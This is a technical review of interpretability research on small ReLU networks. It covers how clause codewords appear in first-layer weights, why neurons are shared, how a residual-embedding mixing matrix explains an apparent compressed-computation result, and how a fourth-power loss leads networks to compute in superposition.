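The first-layer weights form a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each input. Adler and colleagues describe how they interpreted this table in *Cracking the code*, a 2025 article for the software company Red Hat. In its original order, the table shows little except that neuron 2 hardly contributes to the computation. They first rearranged the columns so that the two variables of each clause were side by side. Neighbouring columns then had the same values in many rows, though not all.

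Next they kept only the rows of neurons with a positive output weight, which push the answer towards "true". In these rows, the columns for the two inputs in each clause were almost identical. For example, x₃ and x₁₁ both have positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. That set is the codeword for x₃ ∧ x₁₁. The codeword for x₉ ∧ x₁₃ is neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14, and for x₅ ∧ x₁₂ it is neurons 6, 8, 9, 10 and 15.

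Each of these positive neurons also has a clearly negative bias, so for each of its clauses it computes a function close to the hand-built ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ - 1), with a learned number in place of the 1.

The codewords overlap. Neuron 6 belongs to all three of those listed, and neuron 4 belongs to the codewords of four clauses: x₃ ∧ x₁₁, x₀ ∧ x₄, x₇ ∧ x₁₅ and x₁ ∧ x₁₄. Neuron 4 alone doesn't distinguish x₃ and x₁₁, which make the formula true, from x₃ and x₄, which don't. The rest of the codeword separates the two cases, because x₃ and x₁₁ activate six positive neurons, while x₃ and x₄ activate only neurons 0 and 4.

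Other false inputs come closer to a true one. The table gives the total activation of the positive neurons in a simplified version of the network, where every weight in a codeword is 1, all other weights are 0 and every bias is -1.

| Active inputs | Formula | Positive neurons active | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ and x₁₁ | true | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 | 6 |
| x₉ and x₁₃ | true | 0, 6, 8, 14 | 4 |
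| x₃ and x₄ | false | 0, 4 | 2 |
| x₃ and x₅ | false | 6, 10, 15 | 3 |
| x₃, x₅ and x₉ | false | 0, 6, 8, 10, 15 | 6 |

The last input makes no clause true, but its total is as high as that of x₃ and x₁₁ and higher than that of x₉ and x₁₃, so with equal output weights, no threshold on this total could classify all five inputs correctly.

### Neurons that cancel the interference

The remaining neurons have negative output weights, so they push the answer towards "false". Their input weights for the two variables of a clause tend to have opposite signs. Neuron 3 has positive weights for x₃ and x₄ and a positive bias, so it responds strongly when both are active and outweighs the stray signal from neurons 0 and 4. Its weights for x₃ and x₁₁, which form a clause, have opposite signs and largely cancel, so it interferes much less when that clause is true.

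A simplified negative neuron for two clauses is

N = ReLU(x₃ - x₁₁ + x₄ - x₀)

The neuron outputs 2 when x₃ and x₄ are active. It outputs 0 when both variables in a clause are active (x₃ and x₁₁, or x₀ and x₄). It also outputs 0 for x₀ and x₁₁, which come from different clauses and should give "false", so another neuron with the signs reversed has to detect that pair.

One negative neuron can take part in every clause by having a positive weight on one of the clause's variables and a negative weight on the other. With well-chosen signs, six such neurons are enough to respond to every pair of variables from different clauses. The trained network had at most six negative neurons, since the three codewords above use nine positive ones and neuron 2 is nearly idle.

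This resembles the inhibition in the absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues, where one neuron corrected the error that another caused. Here the output has no ReLU to remove negative errors, but the answer depends only on whether the output is above or below a threshold. The correction therefore only needs to bring the output below the threshold for false inputs while keeping it above for true ones.

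### Recovering the formula from the weights

Sorting the columns by clause uses the formula that the network was trained on, so the sorted table doesn't show that someone could find the formula without already knowing it. Adler and colleagues therefore also tried to recover the formula from the first-layer weights alone. For some examples, they extracted all the codewords and the exact computation.

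Recovering all eight pairs by chance is very unlikely, because 16 variables can be divided into pairs in 2,027,025 ways and only one matches the formula. The weights reveal the pairs because partners have nearly equal weights on positive neurons and opposite weights on negative ones. The biases help distinguish the two kinds of neuron without reference to the output weights.

However, a clause can remain in the first-layer weights even when the network no longer recognises it. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained similar networks and found the same division into positive and negative neurons. They then altered the networks so that each stopped recognising one chosen clause but still recognised the others.

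One of Kodama and colleagues' methods trained the network to increase its loss on the chosen clause. Another subtracted the weight changes that extra training on the clause had produced. They measured how far each method turned the neurons' weights for the clause, using a distance that is 0 if the direction is unchanged and 1 if it turns by a right angle. The average was at most 0.002 for the first method and 0.017 for the second. A search of the first-layer weights would probably still find the clause, although the network's output no longer depended on it in the right way.

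### More clauses than neurons

The second main experiment uses 32 input variables and clauses of four variables each, such as x₀ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₇ ∧ x₉. Adler and colleagues trained networks with 16, 32 or 64 neurons on formulas with 2 to 64 clauses. Eight clauses can use every variable once, so longer formulas have to reuse variables. With 64 clauses, each variable appears in eight of them on average. The networks began to make errors on their training data when the number of clauses roughly equalled the number of neurons.

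A positive neuron now serves a clause if it has positive weights to all four variables, which Adler and colleagues call the 4P pattern. The most common pattern among negative neurons was three negative weights and one positive, or 3N1P. If the weights are equal in size, a complete clause gives such a neuron a total input of 1 - 3 = -2, so the neuron stays inactive. If the four active variables instead come from different clauses and each is the positive one in its clause, the total input is 4.

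To see how codewords depend on width, Adler and colleagues kept the formula at 64 clauses and varied the number of neurons from 4 to 128. They counted how many neurons had each pattern for an average clause and compared the counts with those expected by chance. In the smallest networks, 4P appeared about twice as often as expected, and with 128 neurons it still appeared almost 1.7 times as often. The ratio for 3N1P at 128 neurons was only 1.16.

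If each weight were equally likely to be positive or negative, a clause would have the 4P pattern on one neuron in 16 and the 3N1P pattern on one in four. A high count of 3N1P is therefore weak evidence of a code, and the excess of 4P is better evidence. Both counts use only the signs of the weights, so a tiny positive weight counts as much as a large one.

Adler and colleagues attribute the errors to a limit on how many 4P patterns fit in the first-layer weights. They report that the trained networks approached this limit but couldn't exceed it. As the layer got wider, each clause had a longer codeword and the error fell at about the same rate.

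The number of weights can't set this limit alone. A neuron with 32 positive weights has the 4P pattern for every clause, but is useless because it responds equally to any four active variables. The limit must come from interference. A neuron that serves two clauses with no variables in common has eight positive weights, and there are 70 ways to choose four of those eight variables. Only two of these choices are clauses. With three such clauses, only three of the 495 choices are clauses, and the other codeword neurons and the negative neurons have to correct for the rest.

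The machine-learning conference ICLR lists a version of the work as *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*. That version's abstract describes the result as a way to "exactly quantify and explain" how a network's size limits what it can compute. The counts support a weaker claim. Error and codeword length both depend on the network's width, so the correlation between them doesn't establish that longer codewords cause the lower error.

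The point at which errors begin also affects how to interpret the codewords. A single neuron with four weights of 1 and a bias of -3 detects its clause without error, even if other clauses use some of the same variables. The naive solution, with one neuron per clause, can therefore handle as many clauses as there are neurons. The trained networks start to fail at about the same point, so sharing neurons didn't let them fit noticeably more clauses without error.

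Sharing might still help beyond that point. Suppose half of the test inputs are true, each of those satisfies a single clause, and a layer of 16 neurons has to learn 64 clauses. The naive solution would miss three quarters of the true inputs and get everything else right, so its error would be 37.5 per cent. A trained network with a lower error would have to use information about the 48 clauses that the naive solution leaves out, or a simpler clue such as the number of active variables. Comparing the network with the naive solution on inputs that all have the same number of active variables would distinguish these two explanations.

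Adler and colleagues also found shared codewords in networks trained on other logical problems and in one trained on a simple imitation of a vision task.

### Why share neurons when there is room?

Training led the 16-neuron network to share neurons between clauses, although the layer was large enough to avoid it. Eight neurons, one per clause, would compute the formula without error on every input. The three codewords listed earlier use nine different neurons, so the positive neurons alone were enough to give each clause its own.

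A single OR output also makes it easier for clauses to share neurons. The output doesn't need to show which clause is true, so a neuron that responds equally to x₃ ∧ x₁₁ and x₀ ∧ x₄ helps with both. Only mixed pairs such as x₃ and x₄, which satisfy neither clause, cause errors. The networks that Newgas trained on the all-pairs AND task could not share neurons this way, because every AND in that task has its own output.

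In the simplified version of the network, the OR can be right even when averaging activations over each clause's codeword gives badly wrong values for individual clauses. When only x₃ and x₁₁ are active, the average over their codeword is 1, but it is also 0.5 over the codeword for x₉ ∧ x₁₃ and 0.6 over the codeword for x₅ ∧ x₁₂, although both clauses are false. A trained readout could do better, since there are more neurons than clauses, but training doesn't require the clauses to be separable. The network also doesn't meet the definition of computation in superposition, because it has 16 neurons for only eight ANDs.

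Adler and colleagues attribute the sharing to the fact that sets of overlapping codewords far outnumber sets of separate ones, so training is more likely to arrive at a set with overlaps. If each of eight clauses gets two of 16 neurons at random, the codewords are all separate in only about one assignment in 526,000, but all different in about 79 per cent. Different codewords are enough to separate true from false inputs when two variables are active, since a true clause then activates two neurons and a false pair activates at most one. Inputs with more active variables would rule out some of these assignments.

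The published codewords fit this explanation. If training placed codewords without regard to overlap, the expected total number of pairwise overlaps among the three listed above would be between 5.3 and 8.2, depending on the number of positive neurons, which is uncertain but between nine and 14. The actual total is seven. But three codewords are a small sample, and Adler and colleagues picked them as examples. Counting the overlaps among all eight codewords over many training runs would be a much better test.

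Counting solutions doesn't always predict what training finds. *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs* (Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson, 2022) studied formulas of the same type, in which every variable appears once. Training produced compact solutions whose neurons each matched a single clause, even though many other networks also had zero training error. If the number of solutions determined the outcome, training should rarely have found the compact ones.

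Bronstein and colleagues attribute the result to gradient descent's tendency to favour solutions with small weights. They prove that, in their setting, the solutions with the smallest weights are exactly those whose neurons match the clauses, and that training can't converge to networks that memorise the examples.

Their setting differs from that of Adler and colleagues, which may explain the disagreement. They used a convex network, which normally means that no hidden neuron has a negative output weight. Such a network has no negative neurons to cancel interference, so overlapping codewords would be much more harmful. They also drew their inputs from all combinations of true and false values, so about half of the variables were active on average, whereas Adler and colleagues had at most six of 16 active.

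When negative neurons are available, a preference for small weights might even favour sharing neurons between clauses. A neuron that serves four two-variable clauses needs eight input weights of 1, a bias of -1 and an output weight of 1, so the sum of their squares is 10. Four separate neurons need a total of 16. The negative neurons add to the sum for the shared design, and whether it is still lower depends on how many clauses they serve at once. Overlapping codewords could therefore result from a preference for small weights, as well as from the number of possible codes.

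### Splitting the shared neurons

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested how much sharing neurons between clauses hurts performance. They trained a network with eight neurons on an OR of eight clauses, each with four variables of its own. They then replaced every neuron with two, divided its input weights between them, deleted the smallest weights to keep the number of non-zero weights the same, and continued training. In one version, they kept the weights for each clause's four variables together when they divided a neuron. In another, they divided the weights at random.

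After the same further training, test accuracy was 78.7 per cent for the original network, 88.7 per cent with random division, and 99.4 per cent with clauses kept together. Clear codewords were visible for only four of the eight clauses in the original network, but for all eight in the network that kept clauses together.

Eight neurons are enough for the naive solution, which makes no errors on this task, so the figure of 78.7 per cent means that training found a worse solution with shared neurons. A lower loss therefore can't explain the sharing in that network. This favours explanations that depend on which solutions training can reach, including the one based on the number of possible codes.

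Keeping clauses together also gives the network information about which of the formula's variables belong together. The random division avoids this. Kong and colleagues argue that random division helps because two clauses then collide only if all eight of their variables land in the same half of a neuron. They estimate that splitting each neuron in two this way makes collisions about 128 times rarer.

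However, random division also breaks up clauses. With 32 inputs, the four variables of a clause stay together in a given neuron about 10 per cent of the time. If the eight neurons are divided independently, about 43 per cent of clauses are split in all of them, which could be why random division helped less. Extra neurons alone don't seem to explain the gain, because networks with the same number of neurons and non-zero weights generally did worse when the two halves of a neuron could receive the same inputs.

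With eight clauses, the benefit of splitting neurons shrank as the original network got wider. Sharing neurons may therefore do little harm in a network with twice as many neurons as clauses, like the first one that Adler and colleagues examined. Like Adler and colleagues, Kong and colleagues also put a trainable linear layer before the hidden layer, so the hidden layer no longer had to receive each variable separately. Splitting neurons still helped most in the narrowest networks.

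A direct test of why clauses come to share neurons during training would be to start the 16-neuron network at the naive solution, with a little random noise, and train it as before. If each neuron kept its single clause, the sharing in ordinary runs would depend on the random starting point. If neurons took on more clauses, the loss or the preference for small weights would be driving the sharing. Repeating ordinary training with only positive output weights would show whether neurons with negative output weights explain the difference from Bronstein and colleagues' result.

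Testing for computation in superposition would require a different output, such as a separate linear output for each clause. A network with 64 clauses and 16 neurons could then no longer succeed by merging clauses, and the naive solution of one neuron per clause would leave 48 outputs without a neuron.

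## One hundred ReLUs from fifty neurons: a claimed success and its control experiment

The elementwise ReLU task gives every function its own linear output, so a network can't succeed by merging functions as the formula networks did. In early 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues built a network with 50 neurons to test a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms, described in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. The network seemed to compute 100 ReLUs on a version of this task, with a lower loss than the naive solution. Later that year, *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the lower loss to a side effect of the architecture that effectively changed the labels.

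### Fifty neurons and a residual connection

The network has m = 100 inputs and d = 50 hidden neurons. Each input is active with probability p = 0.01, and an active input takes a random value between -1 and 1. A fixed random matrix E assigns each input a unit vector in a 1,000-dimensional space. The residual stream starts as the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its input's value, and the neurons read from it and add to it. Output i is the inner product of the resulting stream with input i's vector. Training changes only the neurons' weights.

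The target for output i is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). The residual connection carries the inputs past the neurons and supplies roughly xᵢ, so the neurons have to compute ReLU(xᵢ).

After training, the squared error was about 0.06 per active feature, compared with 0.083 for the naive solution. The network treated all 100 features about the same. When a single input had the value 1, the corresponding output was about 1.6 instead of the correct 2. The residual connection supplies 1 of that, so the neurons supply about 0.6. A naive network would output 2 for half the inputs and 1 for the rest.

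The low loss and the equal treatment of the functions looked like computation in superposition. The network seemed to do better than any design with one function per neuron, and it didn't favour any set of 50 functions. Braun and colleagues attributed the low outputs to the squared loss, because scaling the outputs up to 2 would also have scaled up the interference.

They still chose a new name, compressed computation, because they suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should. Their experiments on this were more complicated than they expected, and they left the question open.

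The rank bound on squared error is another reason for doubt. For inputs this sparse, it puts the minimum at almost exactly 0.083, so a loss of 0.06 means that the network's real task didn't satisfy the bound's assumptions.

### The labels that the neurons really receive

Bhagat and colleagues found the difference by separating what the residual connection contributes from what the neurons contribute. The network's output is

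ŷ = EᵀEx + R ReLU(Wx)

Here W combines the embedding with the neurons' input weights, and R combines the neurons' output weights with the final readout. The 100 directions are linearly independent, so training can produce any W and R of the right size. The second term is therefore an ordinary layer with 100 inputs, 50 neurons and 100 outputs.

If the directions were exactly at right angles, EᵀE would be the identity matrix I, and the first term would be x. Random directions are only nearly at right angles. EᵀE has 1s on its diagonal, but its other entries are the inner products between pairs of directions, which are typically about 0.03 in size. Writing M for I - EᵀE, the error is

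x + ReLU(x) - ŷ = ReLU(x) + Mx - R ReLU(Wx)

This is exactly the error of the ordinary layer when its labels are

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

M is called the mixing matrix because it mixes the other inputs into each label. For example, if the directions of inputs 1 and 2 have an inner product of -0.03, then when x₁ = 1 the residual connection adds -0.03 to output 2, and the neurons have to add 0.03 to cancel it. An active input requires 99 of these small corrections.

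Bhagat and colleagues trained the ordinary layer on these labels and reproduced the original results. Using the labels also let them vary M without changing the rest of the network.

### Changing and removing the mixing

If the 50 neurons were beating the naive solution by sharing the computation of 100 ReLUs, they should still beat it without the mixing. Bhagat and colleagues compared four kinds of labels on sparse inputs.

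| Mixing matrix M | Result with sparse inputs |
|---|---|
| From the embedding | Loss below 0.083 |
| Random, with independent entries | Loss below 0.083, but by less |
| Random and symmetric | Almost the same as the embedding |
| Zero | Loss no lower than 0.083 |

They also varied the standard deviation σ of a random M's entries from 0 to 0.08. As σ increased, the loss fell almost linearly at first, stopped improving at about σ = 0.03, and then rose.

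One possible defence of the original claim was that mixing only helped training find a good solution that would then work without it. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with mixed labels and then continued training it on clean ones. The loss immediately rose to the naive level, so the advantage depended on the mixed labels.

The rank bound shows that neither clean-label experiment could have reached a much lower loss, so poor optimisation doesn't explain the results. The same bound applies to a network that does share its neurons, so failing to beat 0.083 doesn't show that a network isn't sharing them.

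The errors on individual features are more informative. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained the network on clean labels with squared error from ten random starts. It learned half the features almost perfectly and ignored the others. The standard deviation of the error across features was 0.999 times its mean. This ratio would be exactly 1 if half the features had no error and the other half had equal errors. Restoring the embedding without the residual connection gave the same ratio, so the embedding alone doesn't even out the errors across features.

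### Why extra work lowers the loss

Requiring the neurons to correct the mixing as well can make their task easier, odd as that seems. A smaller case with two features and one neuron shows how. Suppose M adds 0.1 of each input to the other's label. The neuron can handle feature 1 alone, or it can compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and send 0.55 times the result to both outputs.

| Active input | Label | Neuron serves feature 1 | Shared neuron |
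|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0.1) | (0.55, 0.55) |
| x₂ = 1 | (0.1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.55, 0.55) |
| x₁ = -1 | (0, -0.1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| x₂ = -1 | (-0.1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Total squared error | | 1.03 | 0.83 |

With clean labels, both designs would have a total error of 1 (the shared neuron would send 0.5 to each output). Mixing breaks this tie by making the two labels more alike, so one output vector fits both better. If M subtracted 0.1 instead, sharing would be worse, with an error of 1.23. About half of the entries in a random M are positive, so every feature has others it can usefully share a neuron with.

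The rank bound extends this to 100 features. The explanation it gives fits the published results but goes beyond what Bhagat and colleagues tested. The bound assumes that one input is active at a time and that the network has no biases. It gives the lowest loss the network could have, which training may not reach.

With 50 neurons, the network has to leave out 50 of the 100 directions in the output space. The best directions to leave out are those in which the labels are smallest. For inputs of 1, the labels are the columns of I + M, and for inputs of -1 they are the columns of -M. The embedding's M is symmetric, so in the direction of an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the total squared size of these labels is

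(1 + λ)² + λ² = 1 + 2λ + 2λ²

Without mixing, every direction has size 1, so it doesn't matter which ones the network leaves out. With mixing, it should leave out the directions with the most negative eigenvalues, because the residual connection delivers too much of the input in those directions, and for positive inputs the excess replaces part of the missing ReLU.

For 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the 50 lowest eigenvalues average about -0.27, and the average size of the directions left out is about 0.69. The minimum loss is therefore 0.69/12, or about 0.057, close to the trained network's 0.06. By the same calculation, the neurons should pass a positive input to its own output at an average of 0.63 of its strength. In Braun and colleagues' network, the fraction was about 0.6.

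The formula also accounts for the shape of the sweep over σ. When M is small, the term 2λ dominates, so the gain grows in proportion to M. The term 2λ² grows faster and eventually cancels the gain, because the residual connection's excess is itself an error when the input is negative. For a random M with independent entries, the minimum loss is roughly

(1 - 12σ + 200σ²)/12

for small σ, with its lowest point a little above 0.03. For a symmetric random M, the 12 becomes 17, since only the symmetric part of M contributes to the first-order gain. That could be why symmetric matrices reproduced the embedding's results more closely.

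The number of dimensions in the embedding sets the size of M, because random directions overlap less in a larger space. The calculation gives these minimum losses for 100 features and 50 neurons:

| Embedding dimensions | Typical overlap | Minimum loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | above 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.057 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.071 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.079 |
| No overlap | 0 | 0.083 |

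Braun and colleagues chose 1,000 dimensions because the trained network beat the naive solution at that size, while smaller sizes caused too much interference. If this explanation is right, they unintentionally chose a size with a helpful amount of mixing, and a much larger embedding should bring the loss back towards 0.083. If instead the network were computing in superposition and the overlaps only caused interference, removing them should lower the loss or leave it unchanged.

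### The fifty directions that the neurons use

The trained weights fit this account. Bhagat and colleagues found that the directions the neurons read from and write to lie mostly in the span of the roughly 50 eigenvectors of M with positive eigenvalues. They also multiplied each eigenvector by RW, the linear map the layer would compute without its ReLUs. The top 50 or so kept their direction, but after that the match between the original and resulting directions dropped sharply.

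The experiment can't show whether the cut-off comes from the rank bound or from neurons responding only to positive eigenvalues, because the network has half as many neurons as inputs and about half of the eigenvalues of a random M are positive. If the rank bound sets the cut-off, a network with 30 neurons should keep about 30 directions. If the neurons respond only to positive eigenvalues, a network with 70 neurons should still keep about 50.

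The entries of RW were also strongly correlated with those of M, apart from a constant added on the diagonal. One would expect this if the neurons reproduce part of the mixing as well as part of each ReLU.

Bhagat and colleagues then tried to build the network's weights by hand. Most of the trained input weights were positive or zero, so they factorised the mixing matrix using semi-non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a matrix by the product of two smaller ones and allows negative entries in only one of them. They used the non-negative factor as the input weights.

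The resulting network had a loss below 0.083 for a range of σ, and its loss fell and rose much like the trained network's. Since the weights come only from M, this is good evidence that mixing alone can produce this kind of advantage. However, the hand-built network didn't match the trained one's loss, and fewer of its weights were close to zero.

Part of the gap may come from negative inputs. If every input weight is non-negative, a single negative input activates no neurons, so the network can't correct the mixing that this input causes. Requiring non-negative input weights raises the minimum loss for the embedding's M from 0.057 to about 0.065. The trained network had some negative input weights, so it could avoid part of this increase.

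### Dense inputs lead to a different solution

Braun and colleagues suspected that sparsity made little difference, but they had tested each network only at the sparsity it was trained on. Bhagat and colleagues trained networks at different values of p and tested each across the whole range. They found two kinds of solution. Networks trained with p below about 0.05 treated all features alike, and did worse when many inputs were active. Networks trained with p above about 0.2 computed half of the features with one neuron each and hardly responded to the other half individually.

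Both kinds beat the naive solution at the sparsity they were trained on, so in the original tests their advantage looked almost independent of sparsity.

The dense solution improves on the naive one by adding an offset to the outputs it otherwise ignores, close to their average value of p/4. The network has no biases, but it can approximate one by sending a small positive amount from every neuron to every ignored output. With many active inputs, the sum over 50 neurons varies little relative to its average, so it works almost like a constant bias.

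The benefit depends heavily on p. If each of the 50 neurons computes one ReLU exactly, the best offset of this kind lowers the loss by about 36 per cent at p = 1 and 6 per cent at p = 0.2. At p = 0.01 it lowers the loss by less than 0.1 per cent, because usually at most one neuron is active and the sum approximates a constant poorly. The offset therefore can't explain the result on sparse inputs.

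Bhagat and colleagues built this solution by hand and tested it on clean labels, where it matched or beat the trained networks on dense inputs. They believe mixing makes little difference to it but did not examine this further. The solution does not require features to share neurons for the nonlinear computation, since each feature it handles has its own neuron and the rest receive only an estimate of their average.

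### Single runs and an incomplete mechanism

Shi and colleagues note that the loss curves come from single training runs, with no seeds or error bars reported. This matters little for the comparison between mixed and clean labels, because the rank bound independently rules out a substantial gain with clean labels. It matters more for exactly where the benefit of mixing peaks and for small differences between kinds of M. In some experiments, Bhagat and colleagues also train the size of M along with the weights, so those results show the most favourable amount of mixing.

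The later runs by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim cover ten seeds for clean labels, but not for the other controls. Stefan Heimersheim co-wrote all three papers, so no independent group has yet provided this part of the evidence.

The naive loss of 0.083 applies to clean labels. Bhagat and colleagues used it for comparison with the earlier work and did not adjust it for the mixing. With the embedding's M, a network that ignores 50 outputs also leaves the mixing in those outputs uncorrected, which raises its loss to at least 0.10. The trained network's advantage over a naive network on the same labels was therefore larger than it appeared, but that advantage isn't evidence of computation in superposition, because the mixing creates it.

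The mechanism of the sparse solution is still not fully known. The rank bound predicts which directions a good network should use and roughly what loss it can reach, but it doesn't explain how the individual neurons should divide the computation or why so many of the trained weights are close to zero. It also doesn't explain why squared error with clean labels produced the naive solution in all ten runs, even though some networks with shared neurons have the same loss when one input is active. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim responded to the control experiments by removing the residual connection and changing the loss.

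The "probably" in the title of Bhagat and colleagues' paper is still appropriate, because the original network does share its neurons among features. Each feature uses several neurons, and its output has the shape of a ReLU. But the output is about 0.4 too low when the input is 1, and Hänni and colleagues require a much smaller error on every input. A readout that uses no neurons does better by that standard, since 1.5x + 0.25 is within 1/4 of x + ReLU(x) for every x between -1 and 1.

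## Training the same network with a fourth-power loss

In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained the 50-neuron network again, this time without its residual connection. This removed the mixing matrix, so the labels were exactly ReLU(x). The network still learned the naive solution when trained on squared error, but when trained on the fourth power of the error, it learned to compute all 100 ReLUs about equally well by sharing neurons between them.

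A reader had suggested a change of this kind in a comment on the forum version of *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. The reader argued that computation in superposition does many things at low precision and mainly keeps the worst errors small, so training with squared error on many continuous labels does little to favor it. The reader thought a better test might use a loss that gives large errors more weight, more discrete labels, or a computation with several steps.

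### Even errors across features

Each of the 100 inputs is active with probability p = 0.02, and active values are drawn uniformly from (-1, 1). The neurons have no biases. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained networks with loss exponents of 2, 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8. For each network, they divided the standard deviation of the squared error across features by its mean.

The ratio was 0.999 with squared error, the same as for the naive solution. With every higher exponent tested, it was between 0.028 and 0.046, and for any one exponent it varied by at most 0.003 between random starts.

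A network that always outputs zero also has evenly spread errors, so such errors alone don't show that neurons share work. The trained network's low loss rules out that explanation. The naive solution's fourth-power loss was about 28 times as high as the trained network's. Adding the best constant offset to the ignored outputs lowered the naive loss by only about 7 per cent, to 26 times the trained network's. A random network's loss was 56 times the trained network's.

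### Why exponents above 2 favour sharing

Suppose one input is active with value 1 and its own output is g instead of 1. With twice as many features as neurons, the lower bound from Borobia and colleagues implies that the squared interference in the other 99 outputs must sum to at least g² on average. This interference is the active feature's leakage.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured g by activating one feature at a time and found an average of 0.81. The leakage is therefore at least 0.66. The active output is too low by 0.19, which adds 0.04 and brings the total squared error to about 0.69. This is worse than the naive solution, which averages 0.5 because its error is 1 for half the features and 0 for the other half.

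Raising the errors to the fourth power reverses the ranking of the two solutions. The naive solution's loss still averages 0.5, because its errors are all 0 or 1. If the leakage in the other solution spreads evenly, each of the 99 inactive outputs is wrong by about 0.08, and the fourth powers of these errors add up to only 0.004. The active output is too low, which adds 0.001. The total is less than 0.006, about 1/88 of the naive solution's loss.

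The same reasoning works for any exponent k. If n equal errors have squares that add up to E, their k-th powers add up to

n(E/n)^(k/2)

For k = 2 this is E whatever n is, so spreading the error gains nothing. For any k above 2 it falls as n rises. With evenly spread leakage, the error for one active input is

(1 - g)^k + 99(g/√99)^k

The first term falls as the slope g rises, and the second term grows. The table gives the slope with the lowest total.

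| Exponent k | Best slope g | Naive error divided by shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.68 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 89 |

This explains why every exponent above 2 produced the same kind of solution and why the outputs were low. For fourth powers, the best compromise is 0.82, close to the 0.81 the network learned.

In another post from July 2026, Linda and Phil reached the same conclusion about squared error for networks that only store features. With one feature active, the most symmetric arrangements of three features in two dimensions and four features in three dimensions had the same squared error as the naive solution.

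They then trained small linear networks to store three, four or five features in two dimensions, five times for each loss. With one active feature, squared error led to no consistent arrangement, while the fourth-power loss produced a clear pattern that kept the features' directions apart. The ReLU network, in contrast, found the naive solution every time with squared error, and nobody has identified why.

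Shi and colleagues caution against concluding that storage and computation need different losses in general. Elhage and colleagues' storage networks shared dimensions under squared error, but they had a ReLU on each output, so the rank bound did not limit them.

### From a factor of 88 to a factor of 28

The reported factor of 28 is about a third of the idealised 88. Much of the gap comes from inputs with several active features, which make up about 60 per cent of all inputs at p = 0.02. Leakages from different features sometimes add up in the same output, and the fourth power magnifies the sum. Accounting for this overlap lowers the factor from 88 to about 37 if the leakages have equal sizes and random signs. The rest of the gap presumably comes from uneven leakage and negative inputs, which the estimate ignores.

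The naive solution is also a weak baseline for the fourth-power loss. The linear map y = x/2, which uses the inputs directly and no neurons, is wrong by half the input's size whether the input is positive or negative. Its fourth-power loss is a quarter of the naive solution's. The trained network's loss is about seven times lower than the linear map's, so the hidden layer does contribute, but less than the 28-fold improvement over the naive solution suggests. The comparison slightly favors the linear map, because it has direct access to all 100 inputs.

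The main plot in the paper by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim can also be misleading. It shows each feature's squared error only on samples where that feature's input is positive. It therefore includes the error from the active output being too low but omits leakage into inactive outputs, which accounts for most of the network's squared error. By the estimates above, the trained network's average in such a plot should be about a twelfth of the naive solution's, although its squared error over all outputs is nearly 40 per cent higher.

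Measurements by Borobia and colleagues confirm the higher total. They trained their own networks on the same task with p = 0.01 and found a mean squared error of 0.00119 with the fourth-power loss and 0.00083 with squared error. The calculation predicts 0.00115 and 0.00083.

### Five to seven neurons for each feature

Most of the trained network's input weights are slightly negative, averaging -0.02, and the rest are clearly positive, averaging 0.34. A feature's codeword is the set of neurons that have one of these positive weights to it. Every codeword has five to seven neurons, with an average of 5.5. Every neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, so it has a positive weight to about 11 per cent of the features (q = 0.11).

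When a feature is positive, its codeword neurons activate, and the small negative weights keep the other neurons at zero. The readout has large positive weights from the codeword neurons to that feature's output.

To see the effect of overlaps in a simplified version, suppose every codeword has five neurons, the input weights are exactly 0.34 and -0.02, and the readout weights are proportional to the input weights, with a slope of 0.81 for a single feature. Suppose also that features 1 and 2 share one neuron.

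| Active inputs | Right answer for outputs 1 and 2 | Network's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | (1, 0) | (0.81, 0.12) |
| x₁ = -1 | (0, 0) | (-0.03, 0.02) |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | (1, 1) | (0.90, 0.90) |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = -1 | (1, 0) | (0.69, -0.04) |

The second row is evidence of nonlinear computation. A linear network with the same slope would output -0.81 for x₁ = -1, but here the ReLUs switch off all five codeword neurons. The other neurons receive only 0.02 each, so the outputs stay close to zero.

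In the last row, the negative input cancels the shared neuron, so feature 1 loses a fifth of its codeword and its output is wrong by 0.31. The linear function x/2 + 1/4 is never wrong by more than 1/4, so the simplified network would do worse than the linear function by Hänni and colleagues' standard. The trained weights may do better, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report average losses, not the largest error.

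If two codewords share no neurons, the simplified network leaks about -0.05 from one feature into the other's output. The leak is 0.12 with one shared neuron and 0.30 with two. The fourth power of 0.30 is about 39 times that of 0.12, so a few pairs with two shared neurons can contribute much of the loss.

### Moving activations to another codeword

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the codeword alone identifies a feature. They took the activations that feature i produced on its codeword and placed them on the neurons of feature j's codeword, then applied the trained readout. For every pair of features with codewords of the same length, output j was the largest.

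The result means that the choice of neurons determines which feature the readout identifies, while differences in activation between those neurons don't matter much. The test is fairly easy to pass because the readout for each feature relies on that feature's codeword. It checks only which output is largest, so it doesn't measure leakage or show what happens when several features are active.

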